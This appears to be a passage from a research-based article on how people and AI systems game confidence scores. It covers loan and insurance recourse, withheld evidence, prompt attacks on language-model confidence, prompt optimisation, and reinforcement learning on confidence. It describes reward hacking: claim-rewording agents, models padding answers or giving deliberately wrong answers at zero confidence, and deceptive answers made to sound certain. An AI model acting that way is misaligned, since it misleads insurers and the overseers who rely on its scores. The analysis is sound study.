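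On records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, full refitting settled within a few rounds at every value of *κ* tested. On a partly synthetic set of loan applications, it did not settle when *κ* was 5, 10 or 15. The theory guaranteed convergence only for *κ* below about 10⁻⁸, where people would hardly respond, so it was little help in predicting these results. The stable model had a lower loss than one trained without regard to people's responses, and its advantage grew as acting became easier.

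These results are weaker evidence about real borrowers than the Taiwanese data might suggest. The outcomes were probabilities that a logistic regression calculated from the clients' features, so nobody observed whether a client who followed the advice would have repaid. The default settings also treated the credit limit as by far the easiest feature to change, although the bank sets it. And a lower loss shows only that the model predicts well after people respond, which could happen because people improved or because the model learned to discount their gaming.

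### Can real improvement make decisions less accurate?

Advice can work for the people who follow it and still make the model's decisions worse. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven argue in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) that this is common, even when people really improve.

If a loan applicant has a 20% chance of repaying, rejecting her has a 20% chance of being a mistake. She might then follow advice that raises her score enough for the lender to accept her. The chance that accepting her is a mistake depends on whether she actually became more likely to repay and how far the advice raised her score.

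| Score the advice aims for | Mistaken if the change is real | Mistaken if it is gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% |

Most recourse methods look for the smallest change that flips the decision, so they stop at or near 50% confidence. This moves a person from where the model was fairly confident to where it is least confident. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for the most accurate possible classifier with a 50% threshold, the error rate always rises when any rejected person follows such advice, whether or not the changes are real. In an example with two overlapping groups of equal size, the error rate is about 12% without advice. If every rejected person follows the advice, it rises to 31% when the changes are real and 50% when they are gaming.

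Fokkema and colleagues also tested ten classifiers and three recourse methods on data about income and credit, assuming that every change was real. Because they couldn't observe what would happen to people who followed the advice, they used a separate, calibrated model to generate the outcomes. The error rate went up in most cases on two of the three data sets. On census data, for instance, advice from one standard method raised the error rate of logistic regression from 21% to 30%. Exceptions included a set of decision trees whose error rate fell from 15% to 5%. The proof doesn't cover classifiers that are inaccurate about the people they reject, which may explain the exceptions. On the third data set, where only 7% of people belonged to the unfavourable class, the estimates were too noisy to support a conclusion.

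An error rate leaves out much of what recourse is for. An applicant whose chance of repaying really rises from 20% to 50% has become more creditworthy, even though the lender's decisions about people like her are now wrong more often. The argument is a good reason for advice to aim past the threshold, but a weaker reason to withhold advice altogether.

A lender that foresees this can raise its threshold, as the school did when it asked for 150 books. If applicants only game the model, the higher threshold restores the original error rate but makes some of them do pointless work. If they make real changes, the same people get loans as without the advice, but some have to reduce their risk of default first, so errors would normally fall.

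### What carries over to confidence

Confidence advice has an advantage over ordinary recourse because it can aim for a stated probability, such as 90%. Fokkema and colleagues note that existing recourse methods mostly do not account for this probability, even those designed to give realistic suggestions.

The advantage disappears if too many people game the model. Let *q* be the share of applicants in the loan example whose changes are real. Their acceptances are mistaken 10% of the time and the others 80% of the time, so the overall error rate is

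0.1*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*).

This is lower than the original 20% only if *q* is above 6/7, or about 86%. With advice that stops at 50%, no value of *q* is high enough.

Advice that brings well-supported claims just up to the insurer's 90% threshold also saves it nothing, because at exactly 90%, paying a claim costs as much as reviewing it. But each gamed claim with a true chance of 70% costs the insurer an expected $200 more than a review. If the advice brought the well-supported claims to 95% instead, the insurer would save $50 on each of them, and it would break even if four in five of the claims that passed were well supported.

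Those calculations assume that advice moves a claim to a chosen score, as recourse does. With disclosure, nobody knows where the claim will end up until the evidence arrives. In the earlier example, a sharper photograph would raise 60% of claims like the driver's from 70% to 95% and lower the rest to 32.5%. The collisions themselves would be unchanged, but a model that had to judge every such claim itself would be right 84% of the time with the photograph, up from 70% without it. With the threshold in place, the insurer would pay the stronger claims automatically, at an expected loss of $50 each, and send the others to an adjuster for $100 each. The average cost per claim would fall from $100 to $70.

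The usual objection to advice on effects doesn't apply to photographing a dent, even though the photograph is an effect of the collision. In the model used by König and colleagues, acting on an effect means setting it to a chosen value, as the GitHub tool does, which breaks its connection with the outcome. A driver who photographs her bumper is measuring an effect instead of setting it, so what the picture shows still depends on the dent.

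Their general condition suits advice about disclosure much better than a rule that allows advice only on causes. Suppose two claims contain identical photographs, but one driver volunteered them and the other sent them because the app asked. If knowing which is which wouldn't help an adjuster judge whether either claim is valid, the request has done no harm. Advice to write "third party" fails this test because the phrase stops being evidence once the app recommends it.

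### True but selective evidence

A photograph can pass that test only if the driver doesn't choose it for what it shows. Suppose that past claims with a clear photograph and no invoice were valid 92% of the time, while those with an equally clear photograph and an invoice that listed unrelated repairs were valid only 50% of the time. A driver with such an invoice is better off leaving it out. If 50 drivers do this for every 100 who have no invoice, only 78% of the claims that arrive with just a photograph are valid. The model still scores them at 92%, so the insurer pays them automatically at an expected loss of $220 each, even though every document it received was genuine.

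*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* describes the general problem. If a college accepts applicants who have a high score on one admission test and no score on the other, it also has to accept those who did badly on the other test and left that score out. The researchers measured the effect on four credit datasets. They kept four features in each and made the two classes equal in size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They deleted 20% of the values at random, so that some would be missing without applicants having hidden them. Then they let simulated applicants hide any feature if that would get them accepted.

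| Data | Separate model for each set of available features: honest → selective | Missing values filled with typical ones: honest → selective | Classifier that never rewards hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8% → 54.5% | 79.6% → 79.1% | 79.2% |
| Germany | 63.1% → 50.8% | 66.3% → 58.0% | 63.9% |
| Poland | 67.0% → 51.1% | 71.4% → 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | 66.5% → 59.0% | 67.0% → 61.8% | 64.8% |

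Using a separate model for each set of available features did worst, because it gave applicants several models to choose from. Filling in missing features with typical values worked well when those values happened to count against the applicant, as in the Australian data, and badly when they didn't.

The classifier in the last column consists of several smaller ones, each of which rejects anyone who lacks the features it needs. An applicant gets the most favourable result that any of them gives. Revealing more features makes an applicant eligible for more of these classifiers and does no harm, so applicants have no reason to hide any. The simulated applicants knew the classifier perfectly and always made the best choice, so the losses in the other columns are probably larger than they would be with real people who had no advice.

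A model that never rewards hiding has to treat a missing document at least as harshly as the worst document the person could have sent. This is hardest on people who aren't hiding anything. The researchers compare them to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history, and accept that some of this is unavoidable. An insurer can be gentler than a lender, because it can send a claim with no invoice to an adjuster instead of turning it down. Hiding evidence does damage only when the model will pass a claim without it. In the example of the sharper photograph, a driver who keeps back an unflattering picture stays at 70% and gets a review, as she would have if she had sent it.

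### What the advice should ask for

In *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and Liu (2020) sort features into those that people can't change, those they can change in a way that affects the outcome, and those they can change without affecting it. They call the last group manipulable, and include in it any feature whose effect is unknown. This caution is justified because they prove that if a linear classifier gives any weight to a manipulable feature, almost everyone who can gain by changing it will do so. Anyone who could get accepted by improving could also get accepted by changing whatever is easiest to change. Leaving a manipulable feature out of the advice therefore doesn't stop people from using it once they find it. Chen and colleagues conclude that only removing such features from the model prevents all manipulation, but this can make the model much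 less accurate.

Claims also need a category for evidence, such as photographs and invoices. The results above suggest a rule for confidence advice, though nobody appears to have tested one. If the fact can still change, the advice should recommend actions that cause the outcome. If the fact is settled, the advice should request all the specific evidence whose content depends on the fact, whether or not it helps the claimant. When nobody knows whether a feature is a cause, a piece of evidence or just a cue, the advice should leave it out.

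Under this rule, the app could ask the driver to photograph the whole bumper from two metres away, and to attach the garage's invoice even if it lists other work. It could also ask whether her car was moving, but it couldn't suggest that she describe the car as stationary or upload whichever photograph looks most convincing.

The rule also means that the app can't predict which way a sharper photograph would settle the claim, only that the photograph would help to settle it.

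## Can a prompt make a language model more confident without making it more accurate?

A prompt can make a language model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose an insurer uses a model to judge whether a driver's claim is valid. The model's confidence depends on all the text in its prompt: the insurer's instructions, the question and the driver's own description. How easily that text can inflate the model's confidence depends on how the insurer measures it.

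### Three ways to read the confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every token it might write next. One way to read its confidence is to look at these probabilities at the point where it has to choose an answer. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, let a model reason about a multiple-choice question, add a few words that lead into the answer, and calculate

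confidence = *P*(chosen option) / total *P* of all the options.

If the model gives "valid" a probability of 56% and "invalid" 14%, its confidence that the claim is valid is 56/(56 + 14), or 80%. A variant called P(True) shows the model a finished answer and reads the probability that it would label the answer true. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which the companies behind many leading models don't provide.

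The second way is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question and then rate its answer from 0 to 99. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers the model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the scale.

The third is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If seven answers out of ten are "valid", the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and it gives a high figure if the model makes the same mistake every time.

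Stated confidence is the easiest of the three to change without affecting accuracy. When a model answers first and rates its answer afterwards, changing the second prompt can affect only the rating. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed that a small change is enough. They tested six models, presenting some of a model's answers as its own and identical answers as a user's. The models gave up to 26% more confidence to answers presented as their own. The format of the question also matters. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.126 with confidence in a second format, below the researchers' required minimum of 0.60.

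Zhao and colleagues found part of the source of overconfidence inside two small models. They took questions that a model had got wrong, replaced its answer with the right one, and picked out the cases in which its stated confidence then fell sharply. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced much of the inflated confidence. The researchers then adjusted ten of these components while the model rated its answers, which were already fixed. This cut calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured after grouping answers by confidence.

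### Rewording and padding the prompt

A claimant writes part of the text that the model reads before it answers the insurer's rating question. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how small changes to a model's input can affect its stated confidence. They mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now several generations old, and 200 questions from each of three sets, on medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning. A program repeatedly altered a question in ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as swapping in synonyms or adding typos, and kept the alterations that changed the model's stated confidence most.

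The main attacks lowered confidence instead of raising it. The attack that swapped, moved and removed words succeeded on 42.5% of questions, and confidence fell by an average of 17.6 points when it succeeded. It also often changed the answer, including 42% of the answers that had been right. Results for GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B were similar, though the drops were smaller.

Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks to raise confidence are possible but have less room to work, and their data support this. Average confidence was already above 85% in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and rating method. When a model is 96% confident on average, an attacker can raise that average by at most 4 points. The driver's claim, at 70%, leaves more room, as would any system whose confidence varies enough to be useful for sorting cases.

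Confidence also failed to fall as much as it should have. As the researchers deleted the most important words from a question one by one, the models changed their answers increasingly often, but their average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value, even with most of the question gone. On sentences that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes, accuracy dropped while confidence fell by at most 5%. A prompt can therefore make a model's confidence unjustified by reducing its accuracy without reducing its confidence to match.

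Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested the effect of irrelevant text by putting long passages of Shakespeare in front of mathematics problems. To measure the effect on confidence, they took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had already written, cut off the end, and asked the model to rate its partial solution on the ten-phrase scale. For each partial solution, only the text in front of the problem varied.

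| Text in front of the problem | Share of solutions given the highest confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| 128 irrelevant tokens | 68.0% |
| About 16,000 irrelevant tokens | 90.4% |
| An earlier conversation about other problems | 78.4% |

The Shakespeare text can't make an algebra answer more likely to be right, so at most one of these figures can reflect the true chance, and it isn't obvious which. The problems came from MATH-500, on which even a much smaller model scored 95%, so "almost certain" may often have been the correct rating. The experiment shows that irrelevant text raises stated confidence, but not that the higher confidence is further from the true chance.

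Other results in the same paper suggest that it sometimes would be. With the irrelevant text added, models checked their work less and wrote much shorter reasoning. Accuracy fell in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five models and two sets of hard questions. In the worst case, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6% on graduate-level science. None of the five was the model in the confidence test, so Rodionov and colleagues didn't observe confidence rising and accuracy falling in the same model. But the results give an insurer a reason to worry about claims with long attachments, even when the claimant isn't trying to game anything.

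### Telling the model how to reason and how to sound

Instructions have a stronger effect than rewording. When Obadinma and Zhu added phrases that explicitly asked a model to change its confidence, its stated confidence changed a great deal. They conclude that a model's behaviour changes significantly only when someone instructs the model to change it.

Confidence measured by a model's token probabilities is harder to raise with a prompt. Ozaki and colleagues collected the reasoning that seven models produced on 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five data sets, and used a regression to find which phrases of one to five words were associated with high or low confidence. In one model, phrases about looking over the options tended to appear with high confidence, and words for setting up or checking a calculation with low confidence. Most of these phrases had little connection with whether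 the answer was right.

To test whether the phrases cause the confidence or only correlate with it, Ozaki and colleagues also told the models to use the phrases that went with high confidence. They write that the models became more overconfident, as expected, but their figures are much more mixed.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 62.7% → 61.6% | 33.4 → 31.2 | 96% → 93% |
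| R1 Qwen3 | 75.9% → 81.5% | 19.8 → 16.7 | 96% → 98% |
| Nemotron | 51.0% → 49.6% | 41.5 → 40.9 | 93% → 91% |
| Phi-4 | 79.5% → 71.4% | 19.9 → 20.9 | 99% → 92% |
| GPT-oss | 78.3% → 79.1% | 19.1 → 19.7 | 97% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 27.4% → 29.7% | 32.9 → 24.5 | 60% → 54% |
| Phi-4 mini | 66.0% → 24.5% | 28.5 → 13.2 | 95% → 38% |

Calibration error rose in only two of the seven models, by about a point or less in each. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives a model's average confidence if it is overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, the phrases raised confidence in only two models, both of which also became more accurate. Phi-4 mini seems to have failed completely, with accuracy close to chance.

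Telling the models to avoid the same phrases reduced calibration error in six of the seven. But the five models that improved when told to use the phrases also improved when told to avoid them, so part of the effect may come from simply adding an instruction. A test without instructions gives better evidence that the phrases matter. The researchers made the phrases less probable as the model wrote, which reduced calibration error in several models and mostly didn't change accuracy. Banning the phrases outright sometimes made accuracy much worse.

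In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) separated two things that a model's stated confidence can mean. They asked the model how likely each answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). They tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 734 scenarios from three sets, under several instructions. One instruction asked for a false answer that would seem honest. Another also told the model to sound as certain as possible and report the highest confidence it could justify.

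The added instruction raised average commitment in all nine combinations of model and scenario set, by between 0.14 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen had the largest rise, from 0.438 to 0.850 on one set. Average belief changed by 0.035 at most, and Qwen's fell from 0.073 to 0.054. Part of the rise in commitment must come from the models following the instruction, since it asked for a high number. Still, they gave a high number only when asked about commitment.

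This matters because readers respond to commitment. When human annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of cases. An insurer that asks "How strong is this assessment?" may get a figure that an instruction can inflate, and would do better to ask for the chance that the claim is valid.

On one set of scenarios, a request for persuasive (but correct) answers also raised Qwen's belief by 0.12 in answers that stayed deceptive. All these instructions came from the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A claimant could try to pass off part of her description as an instruction, but Asad and colleagues didn't test how often a model would obey one placed there.

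### How programs search for better prompts

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program to search for effective prompts. The program proposes a prompt, scores the results, keeps the prompt if the score is good, and proposes another based on what it has kept. An insurer might start with "Decide whether this claim is valid", test it on 500 old claims with known outcomes, and find that the model gets 80% right. If the model gets 84% right with a version that also asks it to compare the damage with the invoice, the program keeps that version and tries to improve it.

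The methods differ mainly in how they propose new prompts. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) traces them from AutoPrompt, which searched for individual tokens that draw knowledge out of a model, and Prefix-Tuning, which puts a learned list of numbers in front of the input instead of words. Later programs used reinforcement learning, or combined and mutated the best prompts to make new ones. Recent optimisers such as GEPA have a language model review the current prompt's mistakes and write a new prompt.

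The scoring step usually depends on knowing the right answers, according to the review in *Prompting in the Dark* (2025). *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) instead has a language model choose between the results of two prompts. It keeps the prompts that win most often and makes variants of the best. This selects prompts for the judge's opinion rather than for correctness, so the optimiser will exploit any mistakes the judge makes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies this problem by optimising prompts against one model's judgement and measuring the true reward separately. It counts behaviour as reward hacking when the judged reward goes up and the true reward goes down. A prompt that raised confidence without changing accuracy would still be gaming, but it wouldn't meet that definition.

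### When the score is confidence

Suppose the optimiser gets its score from the model's confidence instead of the known outcomes. Take a group of similar claims of which 70% are valid. One prompt makes the model say 70% for each of them, and another makes it say 90%. An optimiser that maximises confidence keeps the second. An optimiser that minimises the average squared error, which is a proper scoring rule, keeps the first, because its expected error is 0.21 and the other's is

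0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25.

The clearest experiment on this comes from image models. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and test-time prompt tuning adjusts its prompt for each picture without using the correct label. The program makes altered copies of the picture, keeps those that CLIP classifies most confidently, averages the predictions for them, and changes the prompt to lower the entropy of that average. CLUE, by contrast, lowers entropy by changing the input.

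*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions on ten sets of pictures.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 63.4% | 4.7 |
| Tuned to lower entropy | 64.6% | 11.7 |
| Lower entropy, with class descriptions kept distinct | 64.1% | 4.5 |
| Tuned to match the altered copies | 65.7% | 3.7 |

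Lowering entropy raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points, so confidence was of some use as a guide, but average calibration error more than doubled. Some cases were worse than average. On pictures of aircraft, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 23.4%, and calibration error rose from 5.1 to 16.8. On one set of everyday objects, both measures improved.

The third row is a method by Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, who also report that this kind of tuning can raise accuracy but leaves models poorly calibrated. They still lower entropy, with an added constraint that limits the harm. Choi and colleagues replace the objective itself. If *q* is the average prediction for the altered copies and *p* the prediction for the original picture, they minimise

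*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q* log(*q* / *p*),

which is zero when the two agree. If the copies are split 70–30 between two labels, lowering entropy pushes that split towards 100–0, but the new objective is already satisfied when the original is at 70–30 too. Confidence then rises only where the altered copies support it. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) offers another repair, which rescales the confidence of tuned prompts, though so far only for classification.

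These prompts were lists of numbers, and the model labelled pictures. Obadinma and Zhu ran the closest test with ordinary language, but they searched for prompts that lower stated confidence. In one version, they looked for a single string of words to add to the system prompt for every question. On Llama-3-8B, the strings they found cut average confidence by 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random words from the same topic. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 1.6 and 0.8. Optimising a prompt to lower confidence therefore works on some models, but no published experiment appears to have optimised a written prompt purely to raise a language model's stated confidence and then checked its accuracy.

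The usual defences didn't help much. Having a program paraphrase each prompt before the model read it left much of the attack's effect in place. It also changed the model's stated confidence for 34% to 92% of questions that hadn't been attacked. An insurer that used this defence would alter honest claimants' scores at random.

A loop can also maximise confidence for a good purpose. *UNBOX* (2026) has a language model propose a phrase of one or two words, generates a picture from it, and measures how strongly an image classifier assigns the picture to a chosen class. It stores the phrases with the highest scores, then tests their words one at a time. This produces a list of what the classifier associates with the class, rightly or wrongly. An insurer could use the same kind of search to find out, before claimants do, that its model gives higher scores for the words "third party".

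Some optimisers score prompts on a combination of confidence and correctness. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) rewards a prompt for the right answer and adds a bonus when the model puts more of its probability on the permitted answers as a group. If those answers are "valid" and "invalid", the bonus makes the model more certain that the answer is one of the two, without favouring either.

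An optimiser can also score prompts on calibration. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) reports better answers and better-calibrated stated confidence when its optimiser receives feedback on where confidence and correctness disagree and chooses the final prompt partly by calibration. Similar feedback helped GEPA on questions that require several documents, but when a weaker model proposed the prompts, it did not help on a mathematics test and slightly worsened results on another task. In both cases the optimiser needs the right answers. A claimant's software agent usually receives only the score, and may not be aiming for the right answer.

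Choosing by confidence can nevertheless improve accuracy. In *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks* (2025), a model answered each question from several perspectives. Keeping the most confident answer gave an average score of 77.9, compared with 69.1 for a random choice and 60.9 for the least confident answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports gains, but from training a model on its own confidence. Unlike in gaming, nobody wrote the perspectives in the first study to raise confidence. There were only a few of them, and they led to different answers, so a confident answer was more likely to be right. A claimant's agent wants the same answer every time, and can choose from as many versions as the insurer lets it submit.

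### An agent that only retries

The simplest agent rewords a claim and resubmits it until a version passes, without optimising anything. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats this kind of selection as one of three ways to exploit an evaluator's mistakes, along with changing a model's weights and revising its prompt.

Suppose invalid claims score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the scores follow a bell curve. The 90% threshold is then two standard deviations above the average, and a single attempt passes about 2.3% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is

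1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰ ≈ 37%.

With a hundred attempts it is 90%, even though the claim is no more valid than it was at the start and the model may score every version by the same standard.

Retries also make a pass less informative. Suppose valid claims score 80% on average with the same spread, and 70% of claims are valid. A valid claim passes on a single attempt 16% of the time, about seven times as often as an invalid one, so 94% of passing claims are valid. If everyone makes twenty attempts, 97% of valid claims and 37% of invalid ones pass, so only 86% of passing claims are valid. The insurer then loses an expected $140 on each claim it pays automatically, more than the $100 cost of a review. If honest claimants file once and only people with invalid claims use the agent, half of passing claims are invalid.

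Real attempts aren't independent, because each one describes the same collision and usually comes with the same photograph. Much of the 10-point spread may come from differences between invalid claims rather than between wordings of the same claim. The table shows how much this matters. A correlation of 0.5 means half the variance in scores comes from differences between claims and half from differences between attempts at the same claim.

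| Correlation between attempts | Pass in 1 attempt | Pass within 20 | Pass within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 7% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.9, retrying helps most invalid claims only a little, but it greatly helps the few that were already close to the threshold. If the model always gives the same score to the same text, resubmitting an unchanged claim has no effect.

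It isn't clear which row is realistic. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was quite stable under rewording, with an average robustness of 0.913 when the researchers reworded the request for confidence and 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer. That would suggest the bottom row is realistic. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found a correlation of only 0.126 between two formats, which suggests less stability, but a claimant can't normally change the format in which the insurer asks for confidence. Both studies used general questions and compared scores across different questions, so neither measured the spread of scores for one claim submitted many times.

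If the app shows a score after each attempt, the agent can also build on its best version so far instead of starting afresh. Suppose that each rewording changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the agent keeps a change only when the score goes up. It then gains 1.2 points per attempt on average and gets from 70% to 90% in about 18 attempts, as long as it doesn't run out of helpful changes. An agent that made independent attempts around 70% with the same 3-point spread would almost never reach 90%. Unless the insurer limits the number of attempts or hides the score, an agent that began by retrying can run the whole optimisation loop, using the insurer's own model to score each version.

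## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence?

Training changes the model itself, unlike searching for a better prompt, so a reward for confidence can affect every answer the model gives afterwards. Developers usually apply such a reward through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can be of two kinds, and a model can learn to game either. Some developers reward high confidence, in place of checking answers against a known correct one. Others reward accurate confidence, so that the model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

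### Why developers reward confidence

Reinforcement learning normally needs a way to check answers. Someone has to solve the mathematics problems, write tests for the programs or investigate the insurance claims. A model's confidence can serve as the reward instead, because it is available for every question with almost no extra work and tends to be higher when the model is right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for this to work in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. They think the gains come mostly from drawing out abilities the model already has.

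*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's confidence as the only reward. Its method, Intuitor, measures confidence as "self-certainty", which is how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread, averaged over every token in the answer. With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty would be 0 for an even split, 0.09 for 70–30 and 0.51 for 90–10. Self-certainty isn't a probability of being right, so it can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

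They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 mathematics problems, and compared Intuitor with the same training when the reward was for right answers.

| Reward | Harder maths | School maths | Writing programs | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Right answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| The model's own certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

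Training on certainty alone improved mathematics scores about three quarters as much as training with an answer key, and it did better than the answer key in programming. But after only ten updates, the model scored 61.8% on the harder mathematics problems and 81.1% on the school ones, slightly above its final results. It can hardly have learned much new mathematics in so few updates, which fits Yang and colleagues' view.

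### How the reward for certainty fails

Intuitor uses certainty indirectly. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and the program scores each answer by

(its certainty − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

If the model became more certain of all seven answers by the same amount, none of these scores would change. Zhao and colleagues also tried training the model directly to be more certain about whatever it writes. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while Intuitor, the indirect version, stayed stable. They attribute the difference to Intuitor's use of certainty only as a relative weight, which reduces the benefit of inflating it.

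Some inflation remained after training with Intuitor. The model was more certain of its answers overall, though the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was also clearer than after training on an answer key. An insurer whose model changed this way could sort claims better but would have to set a new threshold.

In another experiment, a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. By about the hundredth update, the model in training had learned to raise its score by attaching a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training scored its own answers, so that the scorer was updated throughout training too. An insurer's model is also frozen between updates, so a developer who trained a claims agent on its scores might end up with an agent that pads claims with easy, irrelevant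 material. Similarly, passages of Shakespeare raised another model's stated confidence.

Even the indirect version caused problems in a larger model of 7 billion parameters. With the original settings, the model solved the problem and then started on an unrelated one, and this got worse with training. A simpler prompt, smaller updates and more answers per problem fixed this. Other measures of confidence did worse. Rewarding low entropy in a model of 1.5 billion parameters eventually made it produce the same character whatever the prompt. In the 3-billion model, the same reward raised accuracy to about Intuitor's peak, but accuracy then steadily declined.

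*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes early success followed by collapse, and reports that small training sets prevent the collapse. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the settings can delay the failure but can't supply the missing evidence from outside the model about whether its answers are right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer who does have an answer key can reward the model for judging its own chances accurately. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model state its confidence *s* before answering each question. They sampled a group of answers, calculated the share that were right, *p̂*, and gave the model a confidence reward of

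−(*s* − *p̂*)².

In one experiment, they trained a model for accuracy first and then only on this reward. The confidence reward rose, but the responses became drastically shorter, and some were refusals. Asked to find *x* so that the vectors (2, 1) and (*x*, −1) are parallel, the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. (The answer is −2.)

This reward favours predictable results rather than high confidence, and the easiest result for a model to guarantee is failure. If a model samples 16 answers to a question that it gets right 60% of the time, the share of right answers varies by chance, so even a forecast of exactly 60% loses 0.6 × 0.4 / 16 = 0.015 on average. A model that always refuses and states zero confidence loses nothing.

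Li and colleagues avoid this by training for both goals at once. The confidence reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence, and a reward for correctness affects only the answer, so the model can't improve its confidence reward by changing its answers. On mathematics, this cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.52 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 43.7% to 47.9%. Adding the two rewards together and applying the total to the whole response gave higher accuracy in mathematics (52.8%, compared with 49.9% for separate rewards in the same test) but a larger calibration error in programming (0.23, compared with 0.15). Accuracy didn't collapse in either version, so the main protection seems to be rewarding correct answers, whether or not the two rewards are kept separate.

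### A rule can be proper and still reward wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out when a combined reward is safe. A model answers a question and states a confidence *c*. It earns *f*(*c*) if the answer is right and *g*(*c*) if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is

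*p* *f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*c*).

The Brier score, the best-known proper scoring rule, sets *f*(*c*) = −(1 − *c*)² and *g*(*c*) = −*c*². A model with a 60% chance of being right that says so expects

0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24.

If it says 90% instead, it expects −0.33. Any other false figure also lowers the expected reward, which is what makes the rule proper.

But the model controls its answer as well as its stated confidence. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, it earns 0, which is better than −0.24. The Brier score therefore rewards the model for stating honest confidence in whatever answer it gives, but not for giving its best answer.

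Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer solves the problem. The honest model's expected reward is now 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0. In general, the honest model's expected reward is *p*², which is positive for any *p* above 0 and rises with *p*. Tan and colleagues credit this scheme to earlier work by Damani and colleagues.

The balance between the two parts matters. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty to put more weight on calibration, the honest expectation becomes

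*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1),

which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The table shows what an honest model expects under each scheme. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 in all of them.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Plus 1 for a right answer | Plus 1, with the Brier penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
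| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A test of calibration wouldn't catch this kind of gaming. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. So is a model that could be right 60% of the time but answers properly only one time in three, writes gibberish otherwise, and always states 20%. Under the Brier score alone, its average score is −0.16, which is better than the −0.24 it would get by always answering properly and stating 60%.

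### Conditions for a reward that doesn't pay for wrong answers

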